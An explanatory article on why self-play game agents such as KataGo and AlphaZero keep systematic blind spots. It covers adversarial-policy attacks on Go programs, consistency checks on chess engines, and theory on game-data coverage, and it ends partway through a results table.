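# Why self-play learners struggle to correct systematic blind spots

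## What is self-play, and what is a blind spot?

Self-play trains a game-playing program, or agent, on games between copies of itself. The agent needs no human games to imitate, because the rules determine who won and training adjusts the agent to fit the results. Researchers used versions of the method for decades in checkers, backgammon and chess. It became famous in October 2017, when the company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and, after three days of training, won all 100 games against the earlier program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, called the program "its own teacher" and argued that human knowledge no longer limited it.

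A program trained by self-play can still misjudge a whole class of positions. This misjudgement is a blind spot if it is in the same direction across the class and persists as training continues. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far above human level but misjudges groups of stones that form a closed loop.

### Learning from wins and losses

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to get more reward. In Go, the only reward is the result z at the end of the game, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Chess adds 0 for a draw. Go is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, and both players see the whole board.

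A policy assigns a probability to every legal move in every position. The value of a position is the result a player can expect from it, which depends on who plays the rest of the game. V^π(s) is the average result from position s when the current agent, with policy π, plays both sides. V∗(s) is the result when both sides play perfectly, meaning that each uses the strategy with the best worst-case result. In Go without ties, V∗(s) is always +1 (a win) or −1 (a loss), while V^π(s) can be anywhere from −1 to +1.

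### The AlphaZero training loop

KataGo follows the pattern of AlphaZero, DeepMind's extension of AlphaGo Zero to chess and the Japanese game shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which is built around one neural network with adjustable parameters θ. The network takes a position s and returns p, a list of move probabilities, and v, an estimate between −1 and +1 of the final result for the player to move. We can call the part that produces p the policy network and the part that produces v the value network, although they share most of their layers. A move's prior is the probability the policy network gives it before any search. At the start θ is random, so the outputs are worthless.

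Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) improves on them by looking ahead. Each pass through the search tree, or visit, follows a line of moves from the current position, favouring moves with a high prior, a high average value so far and few earlier visits. When the line reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search adds that estimate to the running average of every move along the line. AlphaZero made 800 visits per move during training. The search visits moves more often if they keep leading to good estimates, and each move's share of the visits becomes its probability in a new list, π.

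The agent plays a complete game in this way, choosing both sides' moves by search. Some randomness keeps the games varied. AlphaGo Zero sampled its first 30 moves in proportion to their visits, and at every turn it mixed random noise into the priors with a weight of one quarter (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). The noise gives every move some chance of being tried, though the search can still reject it. When the game ends, the rules determine z, and the program stores every position with its π and z.

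Training then adjusts θ on examples drawn at random from the replay window, which holds the most recent games. AlphaGo Zero's window held 500,000 games. The adjusted network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network replaced the current one only if it won more than 55% of the trial games between them. AlphaZero always used the latest network, without a trial, and played 21 million games in its Go training run.

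The search usually picks much better moves than the raw network, so training the network to match π improves its policy. The game results then measure how good the improved policy is. David Wu, who created KataGo, described this process as circular in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, because the network learns from a stronger player that is only the same network with search added.

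The adjustment of θ aims to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalises wrong forecasts of the result. If the network gave a position v = 0.9 and the player went on to lose, the penalty is (−1 − 0.9)² = 3.61; after a win it is 0.01. Over many games from similar positions, the forecast with the smallest total penalty is the average result. Suppose the agent wins 95 games in 100 against copies of itself from some kind of position, but would lose every game from there against a perfect opponent. The forecast that minimises the penalty is 0.9, although the true value, V∗, is −1. The value network learns V^π, the average outcome of the agent's own play, because the loss doesn't include V∗.

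The term −Σₐ π(a) log p(a), the cross-entropy, sums over all legal moves a and is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's. A move that received no visits has a target of zero, so training pushes its prior down. The last term is the sum of the squared parameters times a small constant c, which was 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. It discourages extreme parameter values, and so discourages memorising accidents in particular games.

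KataGo uses a similar loss. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2020) replaced the squared error with a cross-entropy on win and loss, and added terms for predicting the final score and which player ends up owning each point on the board.

### The Go a reader needs

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an intersection of a 19-by-19 grid or passing. Stones never move once they are on the board. Tromp and Taylor's *The game of Go* reduces the rules to ten short statements, and KataGo trains on variants of these rules.

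Stones of one colour that touch horizontally or vertically form a connected string. The empty points next to the string are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy string captures it and removes its stones. The game ends when both players pass in a row. Each player then scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point bordered only by their colour. White usually receives a few extra points for moving second.

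Whether a group of stones survives depends on its eyes, the empty spaces it encloses. If a group has only one eye, a single point in size, the opponent can fill every outside liberty and then play inside the eye, which removes the last liberty and captures the group. If it has two separate eyes, a stone played into either one has no liberties and captures nothing, because the group still has the other eye. A group is alive if it has two eyes or can always make them, and dead if it cannot avoid capture, even while its stones are on the board. Human players usually agree at the end of the game on which stones are dead and remove them, but the bare rules that programs use count every stone left on the board.

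The superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, so players can't capture and recapture the same stone indefinitely. Every game is therefore finite, which gives every position a definite V∗. Tournaments often use looser rules. According to KataGo's rules page, Chinese tournaments normally apply only a simple ko rule, which bars immediate recapture.

### When an error counts as a blind spot

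The value network's estimate for a position s is V̂(s), and its error is V̂(s) − V∗(s), where V∗(s) is the position's true value. A blind spot is a class of positions across which this error has the same sign and keeps it as training continues.

Because v is an estimate for the player to move, its sign flips every turn, so the error must be measured from one fixed side, such as that of the player who owns the endangered group. The class must also be defined by something visible on the board, such as the shape of a group. If it consisted of all lost positions, any estimate even slightly above −1 would count as an error in the same direction. For the same reason, the error must be large enough that the network evaluates a lost position as won, or the reverse, and the agent chooses its moves accordingly.

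Random errors partly cancel when averaged, because the network is somewhat too optimistic about some positions and too pessimistic about others. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues gave this as a reason to prefer MCTS, which averages the estimates in a subtree, over the older alpha-beta search, which can carry the single largest error to the root. But errors cancel only if some are positive and some are negative. If random errors are independent and typically 0.4 in size, averaging over 800 positions shrinks them to about 0.014. If every estimate is also 0.8 too high, the average is still about 0.8 too high.

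An error must also persist to count as a blind spot, because every network makes errors that training later removes. AlphaGo Zero's early trouble with ladders was one such error. A ladder is a chase across the board in which the attacker leaves the fleeing stones one liberty after every move. Human beginners learn ladders among their first lessons, and Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training. Because it did eventually learn them, ladders were not a blind spot.

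### Superhuman play and perfect play

A rating or a match result compares an agent with particular opponents. It does not directly measure V∗, which nobody can compute for full-sized Go. In the Go Magic interview, Wu said the largest board with a rigorous solution is 5 by 5, or possibly 5 by 6. For 7 by 7, KataGo's answer is only a very strong guess. On 9 by 9, even after months of specialised training, KataGo still estimates a win rate of around 70% for many side variations. Such an estimate reflects uncertainty, because a solved position is a definite win, loss or draw.

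Exploitability measures the distance from perfect play. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, start from the best response to an agent, the strategy that does best against that one opponent. For each seat i at the board, they take the game value under perfect play, v∗ᵢ, and subtract what the agent gets there against its best response. Exploitability is the average of the two differences:

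exploitability = ½ Σᵢ [v∗ᵢ − vᵢ(agent, best response)]

In a zero-sum game the two game values cancel, so exploitability is the best response's average result over both colours. On the scale from −1 to +1, it is 0 for a perfect agent and 1 for an agent that some opponent can always beat. Finding the exact best response would require searching the entire game, which is infeasible for Go, but any known opponent gives a lower bound. If an opponent wins 90 games in 100, playing each colour equally often, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.8.

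Exploitability is a coarse measure. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as one that always resigns. They therefore propose also considering how much training an opponent needs before it can win.

### Distribution shift and sample efficiency

Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, describes self-play as a family of methods that learn which examples to learn from. Training minimises the average loss over positions in the replay window, so positions that the agent's own games seldom reach hardly affect the result. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it later meets. For example, a new opponent changes how often each position arises. In an interview, Wu describes a whole-board problem from an eighteenth-century Japanese collection in which more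 than a dozen connected stones have one liberty left, but capturing them at the wrong moment ruins the capturer's position. This situation is so rare in ordinary games that, according to Wu, a program trained only on normal play is "basically hopeless" at it.

Sample efficiency is the amount an agent improves per game or per example. Wu points out that in self-play the value network gets only one noisy win-or-loss result per game, while the policy network gets a search target from many of the game's positions. KataGo's main run in that paper recorded about 241 million positions from 4.2 million games, or about 57 per game, and all the positions from one game share its result. The run still surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, with roughly a fiftieth of the computation. That comparison measures average strength for a given computing budget, not how quickly an agent corrects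 one rare misjudgement. The speed of correction depends on how many corrective samples the agent gets, meaning training examples whose result or search target contradicts the mistake.

### Why self-play should repair itself

There is a good argument that important blind spots should not last. Suppose that an agent overrates some class of positions and plays millions of training games against a copy of equal strength. Sooner or later, noise or sampling leads the copy to the refutation, the line of play that proves the agent's judgement wrong. The overconfident side loses, and the term (z − v)² is large. The value estimate falls, later searches give the refuting moves more visits, and their priors rise. More games then follow the same line and produce more corrective samples, until the error is gone. On this account, the agent's own copy will find and exploit any weakness that is easy to find.

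Even Wang, Gleave and colleagues, who searched for weaknesses in KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), expected self-play to have already found the easy exploits and immunised KataGo against them. They also cite proof that idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. In fictitious play, the classic version, each player repeatedly adopts a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. AlphaZero only approximates this, using a few hundred visits of search in place of the exact best response and a window of recent games in place of the full history.

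Self-play can also cycle between strategies when a game resembles rock-paper-scissors, where each strategy beats one rival and loses to another. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that real games such as Go become less like this as skill rises, and AlphaGo Zero's training showed none of the oscillation that some researchers had feared. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) lists further advantages of Go before testing defences for KataGo. Go programs are far stronger than any human, an attacker can only make legal moves, and because the game is itself adversarial, resisting attack need not conflict with playing well.

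A copy may not find a weakness easily, because it searches with the same value network that contains the weakness. A line that an outsider would spot at once may look worthless to both players. Tseng and colleagues similarly suspect that an opponent identical in strength and reasoning may discourage exploration and leave the agent stuck. The following sections examine whether self-play repairs its own weaknesses, as expected, starting with those that researchers and players have found.

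## Which blind spots have been found, and how?

Go players and developers noticed several weaknesses in Go programs before anyone searched for them systematically. Wang and colleagues list them in an appendix, drawing largely on discussions with David Wu. AlphaGo Zero eventually learned ladders, but many other programs still misread them, even with thousands of visits per move. Programs also sometimes miss that a very large group is one or two moves from capture. A third weakness is in the Flying Dagger, an opening sequence associated with the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. In some variations, a player who doesn't find certain unusual moves falls behind.

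Wu addressed each of these weaknesses in KataGo by hand, which is possible only once someone knows about the weakness. The network now receives liberty counts and the output of a ladder-reading routine as input, and its training includes a large collection of Flying Dagger variations. Other programs still play some of those variations badly.

People can also find blind spots by constructing difficult positions. Wang and colleagues built one in which Black has several separate columns of stones and can always win by connecting two columns whenever White plays between them. A human can follow this rule easily, but KataGo, playing both sides, lost 40% of the games as Black. Such a position is very unlikely to arise in a real game, so the result doesn't show whether an opponent could cause a similar failure starting from an empty board.

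### Training an opponent against a frozen program

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's strongest well-tested network of the time, the victim, so that it no longer learned. They then trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat it. The adversary could make only legal moves and had no access to the victim's parameters, but it could submit any position to the victim's network and read the output, as anyone can with an open-source program.

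The training otherwise resembles the AlphaZero loop. The two programs play complete games, but the adversary's network learns only from positions where the adversary is to move, because the goal is to beat the victim, not imitate it. The result z now measures success against this one opponent, so the value network learns which positions the victim tends to lose, including ones a competent player would win.

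The adversary's search also differs from ordinary MCTS, which uses the same network for both sides' moves. The adversary chooses its own moves in the search tree as usual but samples the victim's replies from the victim's policy network. A line that works only if the opponent blunders can therefore score well if the victim is likely to make that blunder.

This prediction is imperfect when the victim searches, because the victim's final move may differ from its policy network's output. A more accurate version runs a victim search for every simulated reply, but the compute it needs grows in proportion to the victim's visits. Wang and colleagues mostly used the less accurate version.

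The adversary starts from random parameters and would lose almost every game against full-strength KataGo, which would teach it very little. So it first plays early KataGo networks, which the project publishes, and moves on to a stronger one whenever its win rate passes a threshold. Once it beats the newest network, it plays that network with search increased in steps. The adversary can also learn from games it loses, because KataGo's training includes additional targets, such as which player ends up owning each point.

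### The pass attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary secures one corner and lets KataGo spread over the rest of the board, where the adversary leaves a few scattered stones. The adversary then passes, and KataGo passes too, which ends the game. Human players would remove the scattered stones as dead and declare KataGo the winner. Under the computer rules the stones stay, so the empty points around them count for neither player. The adversary's corner contains no enemy stones, so it counts in full and the adversary wins.

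In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move in these games, its value network always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%, and on average predicted a win by 134.5 points. In fact, it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. An older KataGo network without search lost every test game to an opponent that placed stones at random and passed when passing would win.

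Some Go players doubted that this was a real weakness because the attack works only under computer rules. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, reply that KataGo has no built-in knowledge of how humans play. It was trained on variants of these rules, and the researchers had turned off the optional settings that make it pass in a more human way. The error is therefore genuine, but a small amount of search corrects it. When KataGo used just 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, and at 32 visits the attack stopped working.

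Timbers and colleagues independently used a similar method on a copy of AlphaZero they had trained. In the Go games they published in 2020, their adversary also won through the scoring of dead stones. It kept playing until the board was nearly full, and then both sides passed. AlphaZero's value network predicted a certain win in a position where passing would lose the game. Timbers and colleagues guess that similar boards had appeared only at the very start of training, and that the network had since stopped predicting that they lead to a loss.

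Wang and colleagues cite a later version of that study, in which the adversary won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. They estimate that the 800-visit version plays somewhere between the level of the world's top 300 players and slightly above the best human. This left open whether a program far stronger than any human was also vulnerable.

In chess, by contrast, the adversary beat a copy of AlphaZero saved after 50,000 training steps, but not copies saved after 100,000 steps or more. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the adversary never won a game against the later copies and had nothing to learn from, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a program has no blind spots.

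### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues blocked the pass attack with a hand-written rule that forbids KataGo from passing while it still has legal moves outside its own secure territory. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 of its test games. They trained a new adversary against the patched program, and this adversary learned to capture cyclic groups, which are connected stones that form a loop around other stones.

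The new adversary also beat KataGo without the patch, winning all 1,000 games when KataGo didn't search and 973 of 1,000 when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. With that much search, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. If the adversary played each colour equally often, these results put KataGo's exploitability at about 0.95 or more, close to the maximum of 1. The adversary used only 600 visits per move, and it still won most games when KataGo used ten million.

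This attack took far more computation than the first, about 14% of the amount used to train the victim. Most of it went to the victim's own search during the games. The adversary trained on less than 2% as many games as KataGo did.

The adversary learned other attacks before it settled on cyclic groups. Early in training, it beat weak KataGo networks without a consistent strategy. Later it attacked large groups with few liberties, only some of them cyclic, and surrounded them with single stones that KataGo could capture immediately. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never at 4,096 visits. The cyclic attack became dominant after about 270 million training steps, but it worked reliably against a searching victim only near the end of training, at around 500 million steps. KataGo without search therefore misjudged more than one kind of position, and the cyclic group was the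 weakness that remained exploitable as search increased.

### How a game is lost

A Go expert who co-wrote the paper annotated a typical win by the adversary against KataGo, which plays Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary's first moves are poor, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds 90% before move 10. A strong human in KataGo's position would also have a large advantage.

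At move 20, the adversary starts to build a small, square group in one quarter of the board. The group is dead by normal standards. Elsewhere, the adversary plays close to the edges, which leaves the centre to KataGo. KataGo's stones gradually form a loop around the small group.

From move 74, the adversary takes more than 100 moves to surround the loop from inside and outside, using the supposedly dead stones to help. Up to move 189, KataGo could still save the group and win the game by a huge margin with a single straightforward move. Wang and colleagues think that even someone who had played for a few months might find it. KataGo plays elsewhere, and after move 189 the group cannot escape. The game continues for another 109 moves, but the result is no longer in doubt.

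In games of this type, KataGo's value network typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then drops sharply, often just one move before the capture. In some games, it fluctuates widely before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates change much more slowly and are less extreme.

The error fits the definition of a blind spot because the shape of the group is visible on the board and the value network repeatedly overrates the side that owns it. The error had also persisted through more than 56 million training games. Wu had suggested that programs have trouble judging cyclic groups, but such groups are rare in normal play, and nobody had known how to produce them reliably.

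### Why the adversary is not simply a better player

Wang and colleagues tested their adversary against weak human players to rule out the possibility that it beat KataGo simply by being stronger at Go. One of the authors, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It also played over 2,300 games in a month against the public on the online server KGS, where it received a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

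The results are therefore circular, since the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. The adversary may have been at a disadvantage against humans, because its search used KataGo's network to predict their moves, and those predictions must often have been wrong. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, because the adversary already did poorly against some other versions of KataGo.

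The scores also show how much the adversary depends on a single capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's online collection of game records, includes ten games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them by between 47.5 and 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. It gives up most of the board to set the trap, so when the trap fails it has almost nothing left. It also needs space to build the loop, and managed to do so, and to win, only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger.

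### Other programs and human attackers

Wang and colleagues next tried the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat either program at the settings used. The adversary also had a serious handicap, because its search predicted KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's.

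Human players can use the attack without such predictions. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the authors, learned the method from the adversary's games well enough to use it without a computer. The attacker first places a small group where the program will surround it, so that the program's stones form a loop. The attacker then surrounds the loop and closes off its escape before the program defends, while holding enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the game.

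Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was then the strongest program on KGS. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each made 100,000 visits per move. In further games, he beat JBXKata005 after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine extra stones on the board at the start. A professional given nine extra stones would be almost certain to beat any opponent, human or machine.

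Other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Fine Art with the attack, so a fault in KataGo's code is an unlikely explanation. Gleave and colleagues regard these wins, together with the DeepMind attack on AlphaZero, as strong evidence that the AlphaZero approach is intrinsically vulnerable. However, these programs have similar network designs as well as similar training methods, so their shared weakness does not by itself establish that self-play is the cause.

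### How strong is KataGo in 2026?

Wang and colleagues estimated in 2022 that KataGo with 512 visits per move would have an Elo rating of about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the best human. With that gap, the human would be expected to win about one game in 44. The estimate depends on a long chain of comparisons between programs, most of which never played a ranked human.

A more direct test came in July 2026, when the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, played a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报), Shin received two handicap stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours of thinking time per game. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

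Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5, according to the Korean daily Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), which credits a strategy of avoiding fights and playing for territory. The Hong Kong report 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) also describes a quiet final game and reports that Shin began it with an estimated 99% chance of winning. That figure presumably assumes equally strong play on both sides, since Shin had already lost once with the same handicap.

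Shin chose the Flying Dagger in the second game to settle a large part of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up. None of these accounts describes a trap like the cyclic attack. Shin won his games by protecting a large initial lead, and the match included no even game. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but they suggest that KataGo at 20 seconds per move is roughly two stones stronger than the best human.

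Pelrine, a far weaker player than Shin, had beaten a version of KataGo after giving it nine stones. The two results are not directly comparable, because KataGo's developers have since added cyclic positions to its training. Still, the difference shows that we can learn little about a program's worst errors from its general strength.

### Finding errors without an opponent

An adversary can only reveal mistakes that it learns to turn into wins. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for mistakes in individual evaluations. Nobody knows the true value of most chess positions, but the rules guarantee that certain pairs of positions have the same value. If an engine evaluates the two very differently, at least one evaluation must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

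They applied this idea to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that learned by self-play, and allowed it 400 visits per evaluation. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling rights doesn't change its value. Exchanging White's and Black's positions doesn't change it either, provided the turn passes to the other side. When a player has only one legal move, making it leaves the value unchanged, and the same should hold for the engine's recommended move if that move is the best. The table gives the share of tests in which two evaluations that should have matched were far apart on the scale from −1 to +1.

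| Check | Tests | Differ by more than 0.25 | Differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchange the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions are rare, but some would decide a game. In one position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

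For rotated and reflected boards, Fluri and colleagues also replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm that repeatedly alters the positions producing the largest contradictions. At some thresholds, this found up to nine times as many failures. Stockfish, another superhuman engine, also failed every type of check, including in a version that evaluates positions with a formula designed by human experts. Contradictions of this kind are therefore not limited to programs trained by self-play.

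It is also unknown whether most of these failures are blind spots, because the checks find individual errors and do not show whether a whole class of positions shares them. The checks would miss some blind spots. A cyclic group is still cyclic after a rotation, so a network that overrates every such group by the same amount gives consistent answers. The recommended-move check has a better chance of catching the error, since KataGo's estimate drops sharply shortly before the capture. But it would have to run on positions that contain an endangered cyclic group, which are very rare in collections of ordinary games.

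## Why do the agent's own games not punish the mistake?

KataGo still overrated cyclic groups after more than 56 million training games, partly because the results of those games were consistent with the error. If both copies of the agent misjudge a position in the same way, the player who should lose may win almost every time. The value network then learns to predict the results of its own games accurately, even though those predictions would be wrong under correct play.

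Go players call this forecast the win rate. In Spight's forum thread *On the accuracy of winrates* (2018), one participant explained that AlphaGo Zero's win rate is meant to be the fraction of games it would win against itself from a given position.

### How a lost position can look won

V∗, the value under perfect play, and V^π, the average result between copies, differ in how they treat a move that the agent rarely plays. Seen from the player to move, they are

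V∗(s) = maxₐ [−V∗(sₐ)]

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a) [−V^π(sₐ)]

Here sₐ is the position after move a, and π(a) is how often the agent plays that move. The minus signs appear because the turn passes to the opponent. A single winning move makes V∗ equal to +1 however rarely the agent plays it, but it affects V^π only in proportion to its probability.

Suppose Black has a large group that White can always capture, but only by playing three specific moves. If White misses any of them, Black saves the group and wins. Both copies of the agent rate the group as safe, so White plays each of these moves only 2% of the time. White then captures the group with probability 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008, or in 8 games per million.

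For Black, V∗ is −1, because a perfect opponent always makes the capture. V^π is 0.999992 − 0.000008 = 0.999984. With the squared-error loss, a forecast of 0.999984 has an average penalty of about 0.000032, while the true value, −1, has a penalty of almost 4, which is 125,000 times as large. Even if the network learned the true value, further training would push its forecast back toward 0.999984.

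This example keeps the probabilities fixed, but real training changes them. The last move of a capture is usually the easiest to find, because even a short search reaches the capture. If White always finds the third move, the capture happens in 4 games out of 10,000. The network then learns that the position just before the capture is bad for Black, which makes White's second move easier to find. Self-play can repair many mistakes by working backwards in this way. In the cyclic attack, KataGo's estimate often dropped only one move before the capture, which suggests that this process had barely begun.

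### Two conditions for a corrective game

A self-play game can correct the error only if the misjudged position arises and the opponent then finds the refutation:

P(corrective game) = P(position arises) × P(refutation, given that it arises)

If the group in the example appears in one game out of 10,000, then 56 million games contain it about 5,600 times. At 8 captures per million attempts, the expected number of corrective games is 0.045, so there is a 95% chance that training includes none. If White instead found the capture half the time, those games would produce about 2,800 losses for Black.

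A mistake can persist even when the agent's copy often punishes it. In the position with separate columns of stones that Wang and colleagues constructed, V∗ is +1 for Black, but V^π is only about +0.2 because KataGo's copy often exploits Black's mistakes and wins. Ordinary training still has little chance to correct these mistakes, because the position almost never arises.

Both probabilities are probably low for cyclic groups, because the groups are rare and a copy that overlooks the danger to its own group is likely to overlook the chance to attack its opponent's.

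The copies also avoid the positions that would expose their error. When a single agent learns in a fixed environment, it tends to correct an overrated action by trying it and receiving less reward than expected. In self-play, an opponent with the same estimates has to cause that lower reward. If both copies give Black a 99% chance of winning from a position, White steers away from it. If the position arises anyway, White has no apparent reason to prepare the capture.

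The cyclic attack requires a player to act against this judgement for most of the game. Within the first ten moves, a copy of the agent playing the adversary's side would estimate its chance of winning at less than 10%, and it would choose different moves long before the trap formed.

When the agent underrates a good move, it can leave even less evidence of the mistake, because it stops playing the move. KataGo's documentation says that a search that consistently undervalues a tactic can fill the entire replay window with games that reinforce the mistake. The move's prior then falls to nearly zero, and the random noise added to the priors doesn't always prevent this.

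KataGo plays some deliberately unusual games. Wu wanted it to handle positions in which both players have made large mistakes, since amateurs use it to analyse their games. In 5% of training games, the program interrupts normal play after an average of about nine turns on a full-sized board. It picks between three and ten legal moves at random, plays the one its network rates highest, adjusts White's extra points to make the game fair, and continues to the end. But this adds only one unusual move early in the game, and a loop of stones takes many moves to complete.

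KataGo also tries an alternative move in 2.5% of positions, often later in the game. It usually searches the new position and trains on the search's estimated win rate instead of playing the variation to the end for a game result. This training example can therefore contradict the value network only if the search reveals the error.

### What happens when a program resigns

Programs often resign games they evaluate as hopeless to save computation. The training data then record a loss for the side that resigned, even though the game was not played to the end. In the worked example, White would resign a won position because both copies evaluate it as lost. The game would be recorded as another win for Black, and even the 8-in-a-million chance of a correction would disappear.

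AlphaGo Zero's developers guarded against hasty resignation by playing 10% of self-play games to the end. They set the resignation threshold so that, in fewer than 5% of cases, a player who would have resigned could have won. But the opponent in these games is a copy of the player, so in the worked example this test would find only 8 mistaken resignations in a million, and the threshold would look almost perfect. The games played to the end can still produce a corrective result, but at about a tenth of the rate there would be if no game ended early.

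KataGo plays all its self-play games to the end. Wu gives several reasons, including less biased training targets and a complete final score. To save time, KataGo instead uses what its documentation calls soft resignation. If the losing side's estimated chance of winning, p, stays below 5% for five turns in a row, the program reduces the number of visits per move. It also records positions less often, with probability

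0.1 + 0.9 × p / 0.05

KataGo records 28% of positions at p = 1% and 10% as p approaches zero. The rules still determine the winner, so an unexpected capture can enter the data with the correct result. But KataGo searches less and records less where both copies are most confident, which is where a shared blind spot would lie. If a self-play game went like a typical cyclic attack, with one side's estimate above 99% for long stretches, KataGo would keep fewer than 28% of the positions from those stretches.

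### Which games would be enough?

In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) study how varied a fixed collection of games must be for a learner to find perfect play from it without playing any more games. They say that the data cover a pair of strategies if every situation and move that can occur when the two strategies are played against each other has some chance of appearing in the data.

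Earlier work had shown that for a single agent without an opponent, it is enough for the data to cover the best strategy. Cui and Du prove that with two players, the data must cover both the equilibrium pair (μ∗, ν∗) and every one-sided deviation from it. These deviations are (μ, ν∗) for every strategy μ of the first player, and (μ∗, ν) for every strategy ν of the second.

The proof uses a game with two choices for each player. The table shows how much the second player pays the first, and the data contain every combination of choices except one.

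| | Second player chooses b₁ | Second player chooses b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses a₁ | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| First player chooses a₂ | no data | 0.75 |

If the missing payment is 0, then b₁ refutes a₂, and the equilibrium is a₁ against b₁. If it is 1, the equilibrium is a₂ against b₂. Both games produce identical data, so the learner cannot tell which one it is playing, however much data it collects. Whatever strategies it chooses, they miss equilibrium by at least 0.25 in one of the two games. The same argument applies when players take turns, as in Go.

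In the worked example, the data would have to include games in which Black enters the lost position and White plays perfectly. Games between copies of π may not include any, because White has the same weaknesses as Black. They show what happens when π plays itself, but perfect play also depends on what happens when an imperfect player meets a perfect one.

Cui and Du also measure how well the data cover the necessary games. They compare how often a required pair of strategies reaches a situation and plays a given move with how often that situation and move appear in the data. The largest such ratio is C∗. With n games, their algorithm's distance from equilibrium scales as √(C∗/n), so the number of games needed for a given accuracy is proportional to C∗. If a required pair always reaches the capture, but only 8 in 10 billion games in the data do, C∗ is at least 1.25 billion.

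The theorem does not prove that self-play must fail, because it assumes a fixed collection of games and a learner that treats every position separately. A self-play agent keeps producing new games, and its network can generalise from similar positions. Exploration may also give rare moves a small chance of appearing. Still, the theorem explains why even a huge number of games may not be enough if the same kind of opponent plays in all of them.

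### Connect Four and Chomp

Some smaller games, unlike full-sized Go, allow a direct comparison between self-play and perfect play. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style agents on Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four of their own. In Chomp, they take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it together with every square below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses.

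For each game and board size, Kong and colleagues trained agents from three random starting points and had them play 60 games against themselves. An exact solver then checked every move made from a position where it could define a best move. In Chomp, these were only the winning positions, because every move from a lost position loses. In Connect Four, the solver ranks faster wins and slower defeats higher, so a winning move that takes longer than necessary counts as a mismatch.

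They trained a second version of the agent with labels from the solver. An extra term in its loss rewarded the policy network for giving the solver's best moves a high probability. This version still learned values from the results of its own games, and its search worked the same way. The table compares the two versions. Its last two columns give the share of positions in which the player to move would have lost against perfect play but won.

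| Game | Best moves, standard | Best moves, solver labels | Lost positions later won, standard | Lost positions later won, solver labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 14.4% | 17.4% |
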